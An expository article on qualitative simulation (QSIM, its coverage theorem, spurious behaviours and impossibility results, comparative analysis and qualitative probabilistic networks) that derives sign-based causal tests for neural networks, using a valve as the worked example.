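When someone opens a bathtub's drain further, the effect on the outflow is positive at first and zero once the tub has settled. We can't infer from the signs of effects at single moments how the tub gets from one situation to the other. For that, qualitative reasoning predicts the sequence of qualitative states a system passes through. These predictions have a mathematical guarantee that holds in only one direction.

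### How QSIM builds a prediction

In *Qualitative Simulation*, Kuipers (1986) presented QSIM, a program that makes such predictions, and proved what it can and cannot do. Its input is an initial state and a qualitative differential equation, which is a list of variables and constraints. A constraint may state that one variable is the sum or product of two others, or the rate of change of another. It may also state only that one variable is a strictly increasing function of another, which Kuipers writes as M⁺, or a strictly decreasing one, written M⁻.

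We can translate an ordinary differential equation into such constraints by naming each of its parts. If the equation contains arctan(u), for example, the translation records only that this part increases with u. Because many functions increase, one qualitative differential equation can stand for infinitely many ordinary ones.

In QSIM, a variable's qualitative value consists of its magnitude and its direction of change. The magnitude is either a landmark or the interval between two neighbouring landmarks. For example, the temperature of water warming between its freezing and boiling points has the value "between 32°F and 212°F, increasing". A prediction alternates between moments when some variable's qualitative value changes and intervals when none does.

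To find the next state, QSIM first lists the options that continuity allows for each variable separately. A variable rising towards a landmark can reach it and stop, reach it while still rising, still be on its way when something else happens, or stop short of it. In the last case, QSIM creates a new landmark at the stopping point. No variable has more than four options. QSIM then discards every combination of options that breaks a constraint.

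Kuipers illustrates one such step with a ball thrown straight up. Velocity is the rate of change of height, and acceleration is the rate of change of velocity and has a constant negative value. While the ball rises, its velocity is positive and decreasing. If we leave out infinite heights, the height has two options for the next moment and the velocity has four:

| Velocity at the next moment | Height still increasing | Height steady |
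|---|---|---|
| zero, steady | impossible | impossible |
| zero, still decreasing | impossible | possible |
| positive, still decreasing | possible, but nothing has changed | impossible |
| positive, steady | impossible | impossible |

The first and last rows fail because gravity keeps changing the velocity. In the other two rows, the height must be increasing if the velocity is positive and steady if it is zero. One of the two remaining combinations repeats the current state, so QSIM drops it. The ball must therefore reach a maximum height, where its velocity is zero and still decreasing. QSIM derives this without using the ball's initial speed or the strength of gravity. It then makes the maximum height a landmark with which it can compare later heights.

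When several combinations survive, QSIM follows each one, producing a tree in which each path from the initial state to a tip is a predicted behaviour. De Kleer and Brown's method instead generates all the qualitative states a model allows and then works out the transitions between them. The resulting graph is called an envisionment.

Some branching occurs because the description leaves out information that determines the outcome. Kuipers (2001), in *Qualitative Simulation*, an overview with the same title as the earlier paper, gives the example of two tanks connected at the bottom by a thin channel. The first tank is full, the second is empty, and the model doesn't specify their sizes or shapes. QSIM predicts three possible behaviours: the water settles with both tanks partly full, it settles just as the second tank becomes full, or the second tank overflows and bursts, after which the first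 drains completely. The outcome depends on the tanks' sizes and shapes, so QSIM is right to list all three.

### A spring that QSIM cannot settle

Other branches describe behaviors that could not happen. Kuipers's example is a block on a frictionless surface, attached to a spring. The block's position X is zero when the spring is relaxed. Its velocity V is the rate of change of X, and its acceleration A is the rate of change of V. The spring pulls the block back towards its rest position, so A = −M⁺(X), where M⁺ is zero at X = 0.

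The block starts at X = 0 with velocity V*. QSIM predicts, without branching, that it moves out, stops, returns through the rest position, stops on the other side and heads back. As the block completes this cycle, X approaches zero and V approaches V*. The constraints do not determine which gets there first, so the program produces three branches:

| Order of events at the end of the cycle | Predicted oscillation |
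|---|---|
| V reaches V* just as X reaches zero | steady |
| X reaches zero while V is still below V* | decaying |
| V reaches V* before X reaches zero | growing |

Only the steady oscillation is possible, because energy is conserved. The energy is E = ½V² + P(X), where P(X) is the area under the function M⁺ between 0 and X. Its rate of change is V·A + M⁺(X)·V, which is zero because A = −M⁺(X). Since P is zero at the rest position, ½V² must return to its original value whenever the block returns there. For example, if A = −X and V* = 2, the energy is always 2, and the block passes the rest position at a speed of 2 every time.

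This argument works for every increasing function that passes through zero. The decaying and growing oscillations are therefore spurious behaviours, which QSIM predicts but no system that fits the description can show. The same choice recurs in later cycles, so QSIM can also predict an oscillation that shrinks in one cycle and grows in the next.

A numerical simulation also calculates each state from the previous one, but the exact position and velocity determine the energy, so apart from rounding errors the simulation preserves it. By contrast, a qualitative value such as "between zero and V*, increasing" is compatible with many energies. When Kuipers added conservation of energy as a constraint, QSIM predicted only the steady oscillation. This constraint follows from the original ones, but Kuipers knew of no way to derive such constraints automatically for every mechanism.

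If we used only the values minus, zero and plus, the three branches would merge into one, because the signs at the end of a cycle match those at the start whether the block has become faster or slower. Kuipers cites de Kleer and Daniel Bobrow's description of a spring with friction, in which the decaying oscillation appears as a repeating cycle because their values cannot express the difference. QSIM's extra landmarks let us ask whether an oscillation is growing, although the program cannot determine the answer.

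### The coverage theorem

The guaranteed coverage theorem states that QSIM misses no real behaviour. If an ordinary differential equation fits the qualitative one, and its starting values fit the initial state, then its solution matches some path in QSIM's tree. The theorem applies to solutions that have no jumps in their value or rate of change and that change direction only finitely often in any bounded period.

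The proof follows the steps of the program. Kuipers uses two standard theorems of calculus to show that QSIM's list of options for each variable includes every change possible for such a function. The later steps remove only redundant states and combinations that contradict the constraints. A real solution satisfies all the constraints, so no step can remove it.

This lets us prove things about a system without knowing its exact equations. If no path in the tree includes an explosion, no boiler that fits the model and the initial state will explode. If the tree has only one path and the constraints are consistent, the system must follow that path. We can show that the constraints are consistent by finding an ordinary differential equation that satisfies them.

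But if one path includes an explosion, we cannot conclude that an explosion is possible, because that path may be spurious. In the 2001 overview, Kuipers describes programs that automatically check statements about the tree. They can prove that something must happen, but not that it can happen. Proofs that something must happen can still establish properties of nonlinear controllers when the system is only partly known.

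A tree can also be too large to be useful. Suppose that g is the rate of change of f, h is the rate of change of g, and all three are positive and increasing. Each may or may not reach its next landmark at the next moment, and the constraints allow all eight combinations. A chain of p such variables has 2ᵖ combinations. Kuipers describes later methods that avoid many of these branches, for example by ignoring the order of events in separate parts of a system unless that order matters.

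### Spurious behaviours that no program can remove

De Kleer and Brown conjectured in 1984 that methods like theirs would predict only real behaviours. *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) reviews several other kinds of spurious behaviour that researchers found after the spring example. One occurs when a variable appears twice in a constraint. If A + Z = A, then Z must be zero, but when A is positive the rules for signs also allow Z to be positive or negative.

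These discoveries also improved the simulators, because a proof that a behaviour is impossible shows what a program would have to check to remove it. In 1992, for example, Pierre Fouché and Kuipers turned the energy argument into a filter that removes the spring's spurious oscillations.

In 2001 Kuipers suspected that no number of filters could remove every spurious behaviour, and that there might be a result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Say and Akın proved such a result in 2003, in *Sound and Complete Qualitative Simulation Is Impossible*. A simulator is sound if it never misses a real behaviour and complete if it never predicts a spurious one. Say and Akın showed that no program that accepts every model in QSIM's vocabulary can be both.

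As Yılmaz and Say explain, the proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. Mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists. Say and Akın translated each equation into a qualitative model, with different initial states for different kinds of candidate solution. If the equation has no integer solution, the model is inconsistent, and a complete simulator would have to reject every initial state. If it has one, a sound simulator would have to accept at least one initial state. A program that always did both would solve Hilbert's problem.

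Constraints can fix exact numbers even when the values are purely qualitative, so a vocabulary without numbers can express a polynomial with particular coefficients. For example, a positive constant c that satisfies c × c = c must equal 1. Then c + c equals 2, adding c again gives 3, and so on.

Yılmaz and Say examined whether a smaller vocabulary would avoid the problem. Most of their proofs use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no procedure can do for every program. They consider programs with only three kinds of instruction: add one to a stored number, reset a stored number to zero, or jump to another instruction if two stored numbers are equal.

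Their qualitative model has an operating region for each instruction. In each region, a clock variable rises from 0 to 1, and then the model moves to the region for the next instruction. An instruction that adds one to a stored number makes the corresponding variable rise with the clock. An instruction that compares two numbers takes their difference, and the next region depends on whether the difference is zero. The model enters a final region only if the program stops. There, a constant that has equalled 1 from the start must equal 0, which is a contradiction. The model is therefore consistent only if the program runs forever, so a sound and complete simulator could solve the halting problem by checking whether the initial state is consistent.

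The impossibility holds for each of these restricted vocabularies:

| Constraints allowed | Operating regions | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|
| addition, constancy | several | none |
| addition, constancy, multiplication | several | exact starting values and no negative numbers |
| addition, constancy, rate of change | several | no sudden jumps between regions |
| addition, constancy, multiplication, rate of change | one | none |

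The proof for a single region again uses Hilbert's problem, with sine waves to identify integers. The wave sin(t) first returns to zero at t = π, and sin(Xt) is also zero then only if X is an integer. Yılmaz and Say add a variable that would become infinite at t = π if any of the polynomial's unknowns were not an integer. Variables in the model must stay finite, so only integer solutions remain.

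None of the four vocabularies includes M⁺ or M⁻, the constraints most characteristic of qualitative models. Yılmaz and Say do not think their results make simulators much less useful, because someone who knew a system as precisely as these models require would not use a qualitative simulator. They think users have more trouble with spurious behaviours that better filters could remove.

No procedure can decide for every model whether a predicted behaviour is real or spurious, but the theorems do not prevent us from settling individual cases. We can show that a behaviour is real by finding one ordinary equation that fits the description and produces it. Showing that it is spurious requires an argument like the one about energy.

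### Comparing two versions of a system

Comparative analysis is the study of how a system's behaviour would differ if one of its parameters changed. Economists use comparative statics to compare equilibria in this way, but systems in motion can be compared too. In *Comparative Analysis*, Weld (1987) asks, for example, how the period of a block oscillating on a spring would change if the block were heavier. His method, differential qualitative analysis, traces the change through the system's causal structure. At any given position, the spring exerts the same force on both blocks. The heavier block accelerates less, so it moves more slowly at each position. If it travels the same distance, it therefore takes longer.

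We have to compare the two blocks at the same position, which Weld calls the "perspective", because the comparison would fail if we made it at the same time. Suppose that the spring constant is 1, the masses are 1 and 4, and both blocks start from rest at X = −1. The lighter block has a period of 2π and the heavier one a period of 4π. At time π, the lighter block has reached the far side and stopped for an instant, while the heavier one is passing the rest position at its top speed. The heavier block is then moving faster, although at every position between the two ends it moves at half the lighter block's speed.

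Weld proves that the rules of this method are sound, so its answers are always correct for the given model. But it does not always produce an answer, sometimes because the question is ambiguous. For a block on a spring, a heavier block lengthens the period of oscillation and a stiffer spring shortens it, so the effect of increasing both mass and stiffness depends on how much each increases.

In other cases, the rules for signs are too weak to give an answer. Weld's program derived that the heavier block takes longer to first reach the rest position. It could not show that the block then travels equally far on the other side, so it could not compare the full periods. Adding conservation of energy solved this, just as it removed QSIM's spurious oscillations.

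There may also be no useful perspective. If someone pulls the block further out before releasing it, the period of an ideal spring stays the same, because the greater distance and the higher speed cancel exactly. Weld shows that no perspective would make the two speeds look equal throughout, so the program gives no answer even though one exists.

QSIM branches when it cannot determine the outcome. Differential qualitative analysis cannot do the same by considering "higher", "equal" and "lower" in turn, because one curve may be above another for part of an interval and below it for the rest, and then none of the three descriptions is correct.

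A change in a parameter can also alter the order of events. In one of Weld's examples, hot oil flows through a pipe surrounded by cold water and reaches the water's temperature just as it leaves the pipe. If the pipe conducts heat better, the oil reaches that temperature sooner but leaves at the same time as before. The rules then imply that what used to be a single interval is both shorter and unchanged. Weld's method uses this contradiction to detect that the order of events has changed, then searches for a new one.

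### Taking the change to its limit

*Exaggeration* (Weld, 1988) presents another way to answer such questions. Suppose we want to know how the temperature of the oil leaving the pipe changes if the oil flows faster. With exaggeration, we imagine that it flows infinitely fast. The oil then spends negligible time in the pipe and loses negligible heat, so it comes out hotter than oil moving at an ordinary speed. We conclude that any increase in flow makes the oil come out hotter. With differential qualitative analysis, we reach the same conclusion by reasoning that the oil cools as fast as before but has less time to do so.

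Weld uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number). An extended version of QSIM works out which events come first. Travelling a finite distance at infinite speed takes an infinitesimal time, while losing a finite amount of heat at a finite rate takes a finite time, so the oil must leave the pipe before it loses a finite amount of heat. In the ordinary simulation the oil does lose a finite amount, and the program generalises from the difference between the two cases.

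This generalisation is safe only if the response is monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the parameter increases. For example, a 6-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm drives a current of 6/(R + 1) amperes through a heating wire with a resistance of R ohms. The heat produced in the wire, in watts, is the current squared times R.

| Resistance of the wire (ohms) | Current (amperes) | Heat in the wire (watts) |
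|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| infinite | 0 | 0 |

With infinite resistance there is no current and no heat, so exaggeration predicts that raising the resistance reduces the heat. This is correct above 1 ohm but wrong below it, where raising the resistance from 0.5 to 1 ohm increases the heat from 8 to 9 watts.

If we instead let the resistance approach zero, the heat also approaches zero, which suggests that a higher resistance means more heat. The two limits suggest opposite trends, so the response is not monotonic. Even if they suggested the same trend, the response might not be monotonic, since the heat could still rise, fall and rise again in between. Tracing the causes does not settle whether the heat rises or falls either, because the resistance rises while the current falls, and the signs of these changes alone do not determine their combined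 effect.

Weld's doctoral thesis, *Theories of Comparative Analysis* (1988), reports how differential qualitative analysis and exaggeration performed on more than fifty problems, and concludes that the two methods complement each other. Exaggeration solves a wider range of problems and often gives simpler explanations. Differential qualitative analysis is safer as a standard for judging other predictions, because it gives no answer where exaggeration might give a wrong one.

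### How far the methods reach

Sacks and Doyle (1992), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Qualitative Physics*, argued that the field had achieved much less than it seemed. They treated the approaches of de Kleer and Brown, Forbus, and Kuipers as versions of one method. After some fifteen years, they wrote, it could fully analyse only a handful of simple systems. They examined a collection of 55 papers representing the state of the art up to 1989 and found 37 worked examples, which they simplified as far as possible:

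| Simplified form | Typical system | Examples | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = M⁻(x) | liquid levelling out between two tanks | 16 | full |
| d²x/dt² = M⁻(dx/dt) + M⁻(x) | block on a spring | 11 | partial |
| two linked equations of the form dx/dt = M⁻(x) | coupled tanks | 3 | full |
| equations without change over time | current divider | 5 | full |
| other | certain electronic circuits | 2 | partial |

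The connected tanks illustrate the simplification. Sacks and Doyle begin with seven equations for the levels, pressures, volumes and flow. The total volume is constant, so the volume in one tank determines the volume in the other. They combine the remaining relations using the fact that an increasing function of an increasing function is increasing. This leaves a single equation in which the volume in one tank changes at a rate that decreases as that volume increases.

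Sacks and Doyle also argued that qualitative simulators answer the wrong questions, because engineers usually want to know how a system behaves in the long run and which starting conditions lead to which outcome. A graph based on signs shows the same cycle for a child's swing that is slowing down, swinging steadily or going dangerously high. An engineer can use energy to prove that a spring with friction eventually comes to rest.

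Engineers also tend to choose a specific equation, compare its predictions with observations and revise it, whereas the predictions of a simulator like QSIM cover every function that fits a qualitative description. Very different systems can fit the same description. For example, dx/dt = x and dx/dt = x³ both describe a positive quantity that grows faster as it gets larger. If x = 1 at t = 0, the first quantity remains finite at all times, but the second goes to infinity as t approaches ½.

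The journal published responses from other researchers along with an answer from Sacks and Doyle. According to this answer, several commentators pointed out that every abstraction leaves out some distinctions. A group that included de Kleer and Bobrow wrote that good representations make the important things explicit and suppress detail. Sacks and Doyle agreed that an ambiguous prediction can still be useful, but complained that these methods remained ambiguous about the properties that matter most to engineers. They also stressed that they were discussing scientific and engineering reasoning, and that success or failure there need not carry over to commonsense or causal reasoning.

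A method that Kuipers and Daniel Berleant published in 1988 already met part of the criticism, and Sacks and Doyle list it themselves. It adds numerical limits to a qualitative model. Kuipers's 2001 overview explains that one can give a range for a landmark, or upper and lower bounds for an unknown function. If two ranges for the same landmark do not overlap, the program can reject the behaviour that requires both. This makes predictions more precise without an exact equation.

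The survey of 37 examples compares how systems change over time, which is only part of what a model describes. The single equation for the tanks shows how the volume changes but omits the pressures and the flow through which one tank affects the other. Recovering them requires the original seven equations. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to using qualitative simulation in place of an engineer's methods than to using qualitative models to describe what depends on what.

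### What an observed behaviour can rule out

The coverage theorem guarantees that the behaviour of any system that fits a qualitative model appears in the model's tree. So if we observe a behaviour outside the tree, the system does not fit the model. We cannot tell from this alone whether a constraint, the operating region or the assumed initial state is wrong. But Yılmaz and Say note that the mismatch is enough for diagnosis, where one can rule out a model with certainty if the device shows none of the behaviours the model predicts.

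We learn much less from finding the observed behaviour in the tree, because the matching path may be spurious. Suppose a block on a spring passes its rest position faster on each cycle. This matches the growing oscillation that QSIM predicts from the original constraints, so the observation does not refute the model of a frictionless spring. If we add conservation of energy, the growing oscillation disappears from the tree and the same observation refutes the model.

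Even a match with a real behaviour does not confirm the model, because different systems can behave in the same way. A quantity that falls steadily towards an equilibrium could be the water level in one of two connected tanks or the temperature of a cooling object. Likewise, a neural network whose forecast lies inside the tree of predicted behaviours may have learned the mechanism, or only what such curves usually look like. If the forecast lies outside the tree, no system that fits the model could produce it.

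## From the sign calculus to test specifications

A qualitative model lists the behaviours a system can show and gives rules for how a prediction should change when one input changes. We can test a neural network against each rule by changing an input and checking whether the network's prediction changes in the direction the rule requires.

The seven tests below are derived from the theory and are not an established protocol. Some have precedents. Engineers have used qualitative models to generate tests for electronic devices, and hydrologists have run sign tests on neural networks without a qualitative model.

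### Seven tests

The table applies each test to a valve, with "pressure drop" meaning the pressure on the left minus the pressure on the right.

| Test | Change to the input | Expected result | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | open the valve further at a positive pressure drop | more forward flow | the effect is missing or backwards |
| Zero | open it further at zero pressure drop | no change | the model gives the valve a fixed effect |
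| Reversal | open it further at a negative pressure drop | more backward flow | the model uses the size of the pressure drop but not its direction |
| Ambiguity | open it further and reduce a positive pressure drop, with no amounts given | "undetermined" | the model gives a definite answer without the facts for one |
| Limit | shrink the opening towards nothing at a high pressure drop | the flow shrinks to zero | the model extends a local trend too far |
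| Transition | keep turning the handle after the valve is fully open | the flow rises, then stays the same | the model applies the rule of one operating region in the next |
| Ordering | set the flow gauge by hand | no change in the flow, the opening or the pressures | the model treats an effect as a cause |

The sign, zero and reversal tests all come from the product rule for signs, which implies that the effect of the valve opening on the flow has the same sign as the pressure drop. The tests work best as a set, because a network that always predicts more flow passes the sign test, and one that never responds to the valve passes the zero test.

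An ambiguity test needs proof that the answer is undetermined, because the rules for signs sometimes give a question mark where the system has only one possible response. Two numerical cases that fit the description and have opposite outcomes provide this proof. Suppose the flow is the opening times the pressure drop, and the opening grows from 2 to 3. If the pressure drop falls from 3 to 2.5, the flow rises from 6 to 7.5. If it falls from 3 to 1, the flow falls from 6 to 3. A language model given only the information that the opening grows and the pressure drop falls should therefore answer "undetermined". A network that outputs numbers cannot give this answer, but we can run both cases and check that it predicts a rise in the first and a fall in the second.

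Some questions in the set must have definite answers, or a model could pass by always answering "undetermined". In *Qualitative probability and order of magnitude reasoning*, Parsons notes that question marks tend to become more numerous as they pass through a network of signs, and removes some of them by adding facts such as "this change is negligible compared with that one". Such facts can also turn an ambiguity test into a sign test. For example, if the opening grows a lot and the pressure drop barely falls, the flow rises.

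The limit test borrows the idea behind exaggeration, but it should check only the limiting value, because the response may not be monotonic.

A transition test has to cross a landmark. For example, if a kettle warms water from 20°C by 10°C a minute, the water reaches 100°C after eight minutes and stays there while it boils. A network that has learned only the warming phase will predict 120°C after ten minutes.

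The ordering test depends on which variables the surroundings determine, as with the gas in a rigid container or under a piston, so the tester has to describe the physical setup. The network also needs a way to tell a gauge that someone has set from one that is working normally. A language model can read this in the question. A network with numerical inputs needs an extra input for it, because the same high reading would be good evidence of a high flow if the gauge were working normally.

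### The valve with numbers

Let the true law be Q = A·P, where Q is the flow, A the opening and P the pressure drop. Suppose that in all the training data A lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and P between 2.9 and 3.1. A network could fit these data with the linear shortcut 3A + 2P − 6. The true flow minus the shortcut's prediction is (A − 2)(P − 3), so the error on these data is at most 0.01 on a flow of about 6.

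The next table compares the true law with this shortcut and two others. One multiplies the opening by the size of the pressure drop and ignores its direction. The other copies the reading of a downstream flow gauge, which always equals the flow in the training data.

| Change | True flow | 3A + 2P − 6 | A·\|P\| | Gauge reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from 2 to 3, at P = 3 | 6 → 9 | 6 → 9 | 6 → 9 | 6 → 9 |
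| P from 3 to 4, at A = 2 | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 | 6 → 8 |
| P from 3 to 4, at A = 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| A from 2 to 3, at P = 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| A from 2 to 3, at P = −3 | −6 → −9 | −6 → −3 | 6 → 9 | −6 → −9 |
| gauge set from 6 to 10, at A = 2 and P = 3 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 10 |

The linear shortcut passes both sign tests with the right numbers. It fails both zero tests, and at P = −3 it gives the opening's effect the wrong sign. It also fails the limit test. As A shrinks to zero at P = 6, the true flow goes to zero, but the shortcut's prediction goes to 6.

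Changing one variable at a time from the centre of the training data would not expose this shortcut. Its error is the product of the two variables' deviations from that centre, so the error is zero whenever A = 2 or P = 3, however far the other variable moves. At A = 2 and P = −3, for example, it correctly predicts a flow of −6. The zero and reversal tests work because they first move one variable to a new value and then change the other.

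The shortcut A·|P| agrees with the true law whenever the pressure drop is positive or zero, so sign and zero tests can detect the mistake only when the pressure drop is negative.

The network that copies the gauge passes all three kinds of test as long as the gauge follows the flow, but fails once someone sets the gauge by hand. The tester therefore has to decide what happens to the gauge in the other tests. If the tester changes only the opening in the network's input and leaves the gauge at 6, the network predicts no change and fails the sign test too. That input describes a plant in which someone is holding the gauge still. A real network might combine the gauge with the opening and the pressure drop, and setting the gauge would then move its prediction only part of the way toward the new reading.

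### Similar tests in software engineering

Software engineers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing, a method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. It helps when nobody knows the correct output. For example, someone can test a sine program without knowing the sine of 1 by checking that the program gives the same result for x and π − x. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) describes finding such relations as the main difficulty of the method. A qualitative model can supply these relations. The valve's confluence alone yields the sign, zero and reversal tests.

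*Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) treats metamorphic testing as a causal problem, because it checks how changing an input affects an output. In the paper's framework, the tester draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, then specifies the expected effect of a change. In one example, which uses the COVID-19 epidemic simulator Covasim, giving elderly people priority for vaccination may change the number of infections, but it should not change the maximum number of doses per person, because nobody receives more than two. The accompanying software can check for positive, negative, zero and exact effects.

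A missing arrow in such a graph gives a zero test that applies in every state of the system. In the valve example, by contrast, an arrow runs from the opening to the flow, but the effect is zero at one particular pressure drop, and the graph alone does not show which one.

Tests have also come directly from qualitative models. Brandl, Fraser and Wotawa (2008), in *A Report on QR-Based Testing*, modelled a device that tracks shipping containers and runs on a battery and a solar panel. A qualitative simulator produced all the states the model allows, and their program searched these for paths to a situation of interest, such as an empty battery. Each path became a test. The device passes if, after any sequence of states in the model, its next outputs are among those the model allows. For the full model, 93 tests aimed at an empty or a full battery covered 90% of the possible transitions between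 states. Measuring this coverage when testing neural networks would show which parts of the qualitative model the tests had not reached.

The closest precedent for running such tests on neural networks comes from hydrology. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, compared a neural network with two conventional models that predict river flow from rainfall and temperature. They trained the network on 671 river basins in the United States and chose 12 basins for the tests where all three models fitted the records well. They either increased rainfall by 10% or raised temperature by 1°C, leaving everything else unchanged.

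All three models correctly predicted more flow when rainfall increased. In warm, low-lying basins, warming should reduce flow because more water evaporates. The two conventional models predicted this, but the network often predicted more flow, especially during floods. In high, cold basins, warming should first increase flow because snow melts earlier, then reduce it because the snow runs out sooner. The network correctly predicted this change of sign.

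Reichert and colleagues then retrained the network on different sets of basins. When they used only basins with a mean elevation below 300 metres, the network's response to warming in the low-lying basins became mostly negative, as expected. Every version fitted the records very well, so the quality of fit did not reveal that the sign was wrong.

### Tolerances, step sizes and guessing

A trained network's output almost always changes at least slightly when an input changes, so a test for zero effect needs a tolerance. When Reichert and colleagues measured how much their models disagreed about the direction of an effect, they left out periods in which the responses were below 0.1 millimetres of water per day. A fixed limit depends on the units. For the valve, we could instead compare the response at zero pressure drop with the response at a pressure drop where the effect is present. If opening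 the valve from 2 to 3 adds 3.1 to the predicted flow at P = 3 and 0.1 at P = 0, the second response is about 3% of the first. For the linear shortcut, this ratio is 100%. The tester should choose the limit before seeing the results.

When outputs vary randomly, each response is an estimate with a margin of error. To pass a zero test, the whole interval around the estimate should lie within the tolerance. It is not enough for the interval to include zero, because the interval for a large effect can also include zero if the estimate is very uncertain.

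The size of the step matters as well. Suppose responses below 0.05 count as zero. At P = 3, opening the valve by 0.01 adds only 0.03 to the true flow, so even a perfect model would fail the sign test. A step that is too large can pass over a landmark. If P goes from −1 to 1, the shortcut A·|P| predicts the same flow before and after, even though it responds to pressure on both sides of zero. Using several step sizes guards against both problems.

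Forecasts over time raise a similar problem, because a measured quantity can pass a landmark between two readings. Das, Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa, in *Using Qualitative Simulation Models for Monitoring and Diagnosis*, compare a simulated water tank with the behaviours that a QSIM model predicts. They count a value as at a landmark if it is close enough, and they add an estimated reading between each pair of real ones to avoid missing a crossing. They record where each quantity is but not whether it is rising or falling, because noise makes directions unreliable. Their method detected four of five faults. It missed a valve stuck closed because the water level stayed constant and no new landmark appeared. They suggest that keeping the directions might have revealed this fault. A test of a network's forecasts could similarly miss a quantity that should be changing but is not.

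Two sign errors on the same path can cancel. In the pressure regulator, a rise in pressure at the diaphragm narrows the valve, and a narrower valve reduces the flow. A model with both signs wrong, in which higher pressure widens the valve and a wider valve reduces the flow, also predicts that the flow falls. The tester therefore has to check each link as well as the whole path. If the network does not output the intermediate variable, the tester has to get its value from the network's internal states.

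Scores also need to be compared with guessing. A language model that picks at random from "increase", "decrease" and "no change" is right a third of the time. If we give credit only for passing all three tests (sign, zero and reversal) on the same pair of variables, random guessing succeeds once in 27 attempts on average. With ten such sets of tests, the chance of passing three or more sets by guessing is about 0.5%. A model that always answers "increase" would score 80% on a test where 80% of the answers were "increase", but it passes none of these sets.

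For networks that output numbers, simple formulas fitted to the same training data are a better comparison than random answers. A constant output passes every zero and ordering test, and a linear formula fitted to the data may pass every sign test.

### When a failure is hard to interpret

In the valve example, the reversal test uses a pressure drop of −3, but the training data contain only values near 3. The formulas A·P and A·|P| fit those data equally well, so no learning method could choose between them from the data alone. A network that fails the test may have learned everything it could from the data. The failure still matters to anyone who plans to use the network where the flow might reverse, but it is poor evidence about how well the network learns causes.

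A fairer test of learning would use training data that determine the answer. Adding measurements with a negative pressure drop rules out A·|P|, but not the linear shortcut if all the new measurements have A = 2, where the shortcut is exact. To rule it out, at least one measurement must have both variables away from their usual values. For example, at A = 3 and P = −3 the true flow is −9, while the shortcut predicts −3. We could then test the network on other combinations of openings and pressure drops that it has seen only separately.

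The expected answer might also be wrong. According to Clark and colleagues, a failed causal test means that either the program or the tester's causal knowledge is wrong. Reichert and colleagues compare several models partly for this reason. If some pass and others fail, the error is more likely to be in the failing models than in the expected answer. If all the models contradict the expert in the same way, they may share a defect, or the expert may have overlooked a mechanism. For instance, the expectation that 10% more rain will increase flow assumes that the change is too small to affect the vegetation and soil much.

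Some expectations, such as the effect of a bathtub's drain on the outflow, are correct only for a particular length of time. A tester who does not specify the time could mark a correct answer wrong.

### Noisy systems

In the valve model, the same inputs always produce the same flow. In medicine or economics, a cause often changes only the probability of an effect. Michael Wellman extended the calculus of signs to such systems with qualitative probabilistic networks. Wellman (2013), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, a conference paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, defines a positive influence of A on B by

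Pr(B | A, x) ≥ Pr(B | not A, x) for every x,

where x stands for the state of the other variables. B must be at least as probable with A as without it, whatever else is true. Signs multiply along a chain of influences and add across parallel paths, by the same tables as before.

These signs can be enough to reject bad decisions. Wellman considers a patient who may have a disease, a treatment with side effects, and a test that carries some risk. The signs alone eliminate five of the eight possible strategies, including testing and then treating the patient whatever the result. The remaining three are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test, then treat only if the result is positive. We could test a language model by describing such a patient and checking that it never recommends one of the five eliminated strategies.

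*Refining Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013), first published in 1995, requires that a positive influence on a variable with several ordered values never lower the probability that the variable reaches any given level. A sign test of a network that outputs probabilities should therefore check this probability at every level, not just the variable's average.

An influence can also reverse from one situation to another. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag 2012, written in 2003) gives the fictitious example of a training session that makes fit people more likely to feel well and unfit people less likely to. Wellman's definition gives this influence a question mark because its sign differs between people. The paper adds a second sign for the present situation. If 40% of people are fit, the probability of feeling well is 0.39 with training and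 0.51 without, so the present sign is minus. If we learn that a particular person is fit, the present sign becomes plus.

The average effect of training changes linearly with the proportion of fit people. It is negative when nobody is fit and positive when everybody is, so at some proportion it must be zero. At that proportion, training still helps the fit and harms the unfit, but the two effects cancel. By contrast, opening the valve further at zero pressure drop has no effect in any individual case. A zero test on a noisy system should therefore examine the groups separately as well as the average.

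For variables with two values, the signs are the same in both directions. If an infection makes a fever more likely, then observing a fever makes an infection more likely. But raising someone's temperature in a sauna does not make an infection more likely. The signs alone therefore cannot provide an ordering test.

With more than two values, even the symmetry fails. As Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, points out, many published inferences relied on it and are mathematically wrong. Suppose that a farmer fertilises half of the fields, with these results:

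| | Low yield | Medium yield | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fertiliser | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| With fertiliser | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Fertiliser makes at least a medium yield more likely and leaves the chance of a high yield unchanged, so its influence is positive. But 80% of the fields with a medium yield had fertiliser, compared with 50% of those with a high yield, so a better yield can be evidence against fertiliser. Tests based on these signs are therefore reliable only for inferences from cause to effect.

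### Confounding

The qualitative approach's most important gap is that it has no way to deal with confounding, where a common cause makes two variables vary together. Suppose plant operators open a valve wider when the pressure drop is small, to keep the fluid moving. At a pressure drop of 6 they set the opening to 1, which gives a flow of 6. At a pressure drop of 1 they set it to 3, which gives a flow of 3. In their records a wider opening goes with less flow, although at either pressure drop opening the valve further would increase the flow.

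A network that learns only from the recorded openings and flows will predict that opening the valve reduces the flow. The sign test exposes this mistake if the expected sign comes from physics, but not if the tester takes it from the same records.

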